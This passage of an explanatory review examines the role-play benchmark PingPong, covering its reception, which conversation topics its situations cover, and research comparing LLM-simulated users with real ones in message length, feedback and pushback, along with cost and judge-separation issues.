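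The correlation also does not show that the top models are in the right order. Any sensible test will rank a strong model above a very weak one, and a few such easy pairs are enough to raise the correlation.

Human votes are the more independent check, and they sometimes favor different models. In *RP-Bench*, where the leading models were statistically tied, voters put Gemma 4 26B, Mistral and Gemini at the top, while large closed models such as Opus and Sonnet did better at following rules. *RP-Bench* tested later models in different conversations, so its votes don't refute a leaderboard from 2024, but they make it risky to treat Claude's first place as proof that people would have enjoyed talking to it most.

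## How has PingPong been received, and do its imitated users resemble real ones?

Gusev first posted the PingPong paper in September 2024 and revised it three times, on 17 January, 9 February and 9 April 2025. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal or at a conference. Its web listing showed neither in May 2025, and *Beyond Borrowed Histories* still cited it as a preprint in 2026.

PingPong has received little outside discussion. *RPGBENCH* (2025), a test of models as engines for role-playing games, cites it, as does *PersonaEval*, Zhou and colleagues' test of whether judge models can identify a speaker. Two papers from 2026, *Beyond Borrowed Histories* and *TRACE Bench*, briefly describe PingPong's design, but neither uses it to score models.

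Gusev tested three of his own Saiga models on PingPong. A developer who writes a benchmark can unintentionally favour his own models, for example by choosing situations he had in mind while training them. Any such advantage was too small to put Saiga at the top, since other developers made the best downloadable models in both languages.

*TRACE Bench*, from a laboratory at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, classes PingPong as a "free-chat" test, in which the simulated user has no list of points to cover. It argues that more turns don't guarantee that such a test covers the whole role. For example, if a card says that a character is afraid of water but water never comes up, the judges still have to give a score for consistency.

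*TRACE Bench* turns each character description into a checklist, with 5,498 items across 200 cases, or about 27 per case. A model playing the user reads the checklist and steers the conversation towards items not yet covered. This method covered 99.91% of the key points in the role descriptions, while transcripts from another free-chat test, by MiniMax, covered 73.74% and took more turns.

The 99.91% is unsurprising, because the user model is told what to bring up. The 73.74% is more informative, and a single PingPong conversation, with 4.5 player turns on average, probably covers less. The eight conversations with each character may make up for some of this. A checklist makes the test more thorough, but it relies on a user who has read the whole description, which is less realistic and which Gusev moved away from in version 2.

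### Which conversations does the test cover?

Gusev checked his situations against real use by comparing them with 12 topics from conversations on Chai, an app where people talk to characters. The version 2 situations cover five of the topics, which make up about 30% of the Chai dataset. They leave out friendly interactions (11.1%) and casual greetings (10.6%), among others.

The five covered topics average about 6% each, so both omissions are more common than a typical covered topic. A greeting can be hard to answer well. A user who accuses Kurisu of being a bot gives the player something to react to, but a user who types only "hi" leaves the player to start something interesting by itself.

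The gap could change a ranking. If model A scored 0.10 higher than model B on the covered topics and 0.05 lower on everything else, PingPong would rank A first. But B would be slightly ahead across the whole dataset, because 0.3 × 0.10 is less than 0.7 × 0.05. Gusev could reduce this risk by adding situations for the common topics and weighting each situation by its share of real conversations.

Even then, the imitated user would match real users only in what they talk about, and could still write in a way that no real user does.

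### How do imitated users differ from real ones?

Gusev's comparison of judges with human annotators can't show whether the simulated users resemble real ones. The annotators read conversations that a model had already held with the player, so they checked the judges' scores, not the simulated user. If that user was unnaturally helpful, annotators and judges could agree perfectly about the player's replies and still be wrong about how it would do with real people.

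Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected data that can show whether imitated users resemble real ones, though for tasks other than role-play. They had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine models and rate the models. About half the conversations were maths tutoring, and the rest involved writing documents such as emails and blog posts. GPT-4o then imitated users on the same tasks, and a GPT-4o judge rated the models in those conversations.

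When the judge rated the real conversations, its scores correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When plainly prompted simulated users replaced the people, the correlations fell to 0.61 and 0.55. These figures are for groups of conversations, so they aren't comparable with PingPong's 0.6 for single replies. Some of the fall must come from the conversations being new, since even two real users often rate the same model differently. In document writing, 78.5% of pairs of people with the same topic and model gave different ratings.

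But realism mattered too. When Dou and colleagues gave the simulator a profile of the real user, including how that person writes and responds, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. In tutoring, the most useful part of the profile was the interaction style, such as message length and how often the user asks for clarification. Writing style alone made little difference.

The profiles came from the same conversations the simulator was imitating, an advantage a new benchmark wouldn't have. PingPong's interrogator has a situation to act out but no profile of a particular person, so it is closer to the plain version.

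In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o Mini, which plays the user in PingPong. Their framework, realsim, compares imitated and real users on eight features, including message length, emotion and feedback. The roughly 1,000 real conversations cover 16 areas, including computer hardware, job applications, nutrition and song writing, but they are all about getting something done rather than role-play.

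With the same average number of turns as the real users, GPT-4o Mini wrote 418 words per conversation, compared with 150. Dou and colleagues found a similar excess:

| Average words per user message | Real users | Prompted model | Prompted model with a user description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths tutoring, Dou and colleagues | 16 | 90 | 24 |
| Document writing, Dou and colleagues | 33 | 124 | 58 |
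| Sixteen task areas, Liu and colleagues | 21 | 60 | 83 |

The description made messages shorter in the study by Dou and colleagues, probably because it covered how a person writes. It made them longer in the study by Liu and colleagues, probably because it covered who the person is, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, and a model given a biography tends to talk about it. A PingPong interrogator given a detailed situation could talk about that too, although its prompt is different and its messages might not be as long.

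The imitated users also made fewer mistakes, revealed more about themselves and gave much more positive feedback. Matching the real distribution of feedback would require relabeling about 45% of it for GPT-4o Mini, but only about 7% for UserLM, which other researchers had trained on real users' messages. Some of the real conversations came from the same collection as UserLM's training data, which probably makes its result look slightly better than it should.

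Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may overestimate chatbots, because real users are vaguer, more careless and harder to please. This is a reasonable inference, but they measured the users and not the resulting scores. The effect on a ranking would also depend on whether an easy user helps all players equally. A weak player probably gains more from a talkative user who supplies ideas. If so, PingPong would understate the differences between models.

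Replacing GPT-4o Mini with a 2026 model might improve the interrogator's English or Russian without making it behave more like a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks in which an assistant uses tools to help a customer. The simulated users again gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

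Simulated users can be too argumentative as well as too agreeable. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compares simulated replies with real ones in chatbot conversations where the assistant had just challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time after both challenges and endorsements, more often than real users did. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude simulators came close to the real pattern.

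The first simulator's objections depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. After a challenge, the simulator pushed back 21% of the time when the assistant was right and 49% when the assistant was wrong, compared with 19% and 24% for real users. This habit would be awkward in role-play, where a good character often says false things. Kurisu, for example, must insist that she is human. A user who keeps correcting her is appropriate in the situation about bots but tiresome in most others. GPT-4o Mini may or may not behave this way, and as Huang argues, each simulator has to be measured.

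PingPong's situations probably correct some of these faults. For example, an instruction to convince the character that she is a bot starts an argument that a polite model wouldn't start by itself. But the instruction doesn't make the model write short, careless messages or lose interest when a reply is dull.

### What happens in role-play itself?

The most direct evidence on whether imitated users resemble real ones comes from *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, whose benchmark, PALATE, compares the two in conversations with fictional characters. The paper cites PingPong as an example of a test whose simulated user follows a scenario. For PALATE, the researchers instead trained a separate simulator on the messages of each of five volunteers. The volunteers wrote about 1,000 messages each while chatting with characters, and rated the replies.

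A judge model tested the imitations by comparing a volunteer's real message with a simulated one for the same point in the conversation and choosing which was human. It would choose a perfect imitation 50% of the time. It chose the trained simulators' messages 56% of the time, compared with 18% for a model with only a prompt and 24% for one that also had a profile of the volunteer. The prompted messages often read like prose from a story.

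The trained and prompted simulators used different underlying models, so the training may not explain the whole gap. But the prompted simulator used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much newer model than the GPT-4o Mini used for PingPong's interrogator, so it would be surprising if the interrogator passed for a real user more often than that simulator did. It is unclear how much this would change PingPong's ranking, because a message can sound artificial and still fairly test the player's abilities.

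PALATE's main test consisted of 1,600 conversations. Each of the five simulators talked twice to each of 16 models playing each of ten characters. The best model varied by simulator. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with two of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one each.

Four of these five wins were by 0.03 points or less on a five-point scale, so chance could easily have decided them. Qwen3-Max's rankings are better evidence that tastes differ, since it came first for one user and 13th for another. But the same three models took the bottom three places for all five users. A single leaderboard like PingPong's can therefore help people avoid poor models, but it can't show which of the good ones a particular reader would prefer.

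The personal scores are uncertain. When a volunteer had rated two replies in the same conversation differently, the judge with that person's scoring guide put them in the right order 61% of the time. With the general guide, it did so 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, the use of related models in several roles. It introduced EYT-Bench, in which a simulated user with a given background talks to a model that tries to be a good conversational partner. The user, the tested model and the judge must come from different model families, so that the judge doesn't reward text like its own. The paper doesn't cite PingPong, and the tested model doesn't play a fictional character.

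Gong and colleagues did not follow this rule in their main experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the simulated user and the judge in all 3,400 conversations, and it was also one of the 17 models tested. They list the overlap between user and judge as a limitation. PingPong would also break the rule, since its interrogator and one of its judges both come from OpenAI, and its players include models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Full separation is hard in a test of many models because almost every strong judge has related models on the leaderboard.

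In EYT-Bench, the simulator also records at each turn why its user is talking, for example to relieve stress or to seek approval, and the tested model has to guess the reason. On one set of backgrounds, nearly all models scored between 3.15 and 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, while their accuracy at guessing the reason ranged from 8% to 80%. PingPong's top scores are similarly close together. Asking those players what the user wanted could separate them better, and the situation already contains the answer.

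### Should models test other models?

Gusev ends his paper with the view that the future of benchmarks lies in interaction with other models. An experiment in *Beyond Borrowed Histories* supports him on a central point. The researchers took five long role-play conversations, kept the user's side fixed and rewrote the character's earlier replies to make them better or worse. Four models then continued the conversations. Their scores rose by about 0.21 points on a five-point scale after good replies and fell by about 0.13 after bad ones. A test with a prewritten conversation therefore partly measures the quality of replies that the tested model didn't write. PingPong avoids this because the model playing the character writes all of that character's replies.

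Cost also favours Gusev's use of simulated users. In *SimulatorArena*, a conversation with a real person cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for document writing, compared with about ten cents for the best simulators. At the human rates, testing a new model with people on PingPong's 64 pairings would cost $340 to $420 instead of less than $3.

An occasional check with people would still be affordable, at roughly $2,700 to $3,300 for eight players with 64 conversations each. It would show whether real users produce the same ranking as GPT-4o Mini. *TRACE Bench* reports that its rankings stayed stable when another model took over the user's role. That is encouraging, but two models can share unrealistic habits, so it doesn't replace a comparison with people.

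The case against Gusev's view applies mostly to simulated users made from a prompt alone. Training simulators on real behaviour has helped outside role-play too. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate simulator for each of 30 chess players, using records of real games. On average, these simulators predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with a prompt. Such training needs records from real people, and private conversations with a fictional companion are harder to get than chess games. PALATE's volunteers agreed to the release of both their anonymised conversations and the simulators trained on them, so a hobbyist could try one of these simulators in place of GPT-4o Mini. PingPong's Russian half would probably need its own volunteers.
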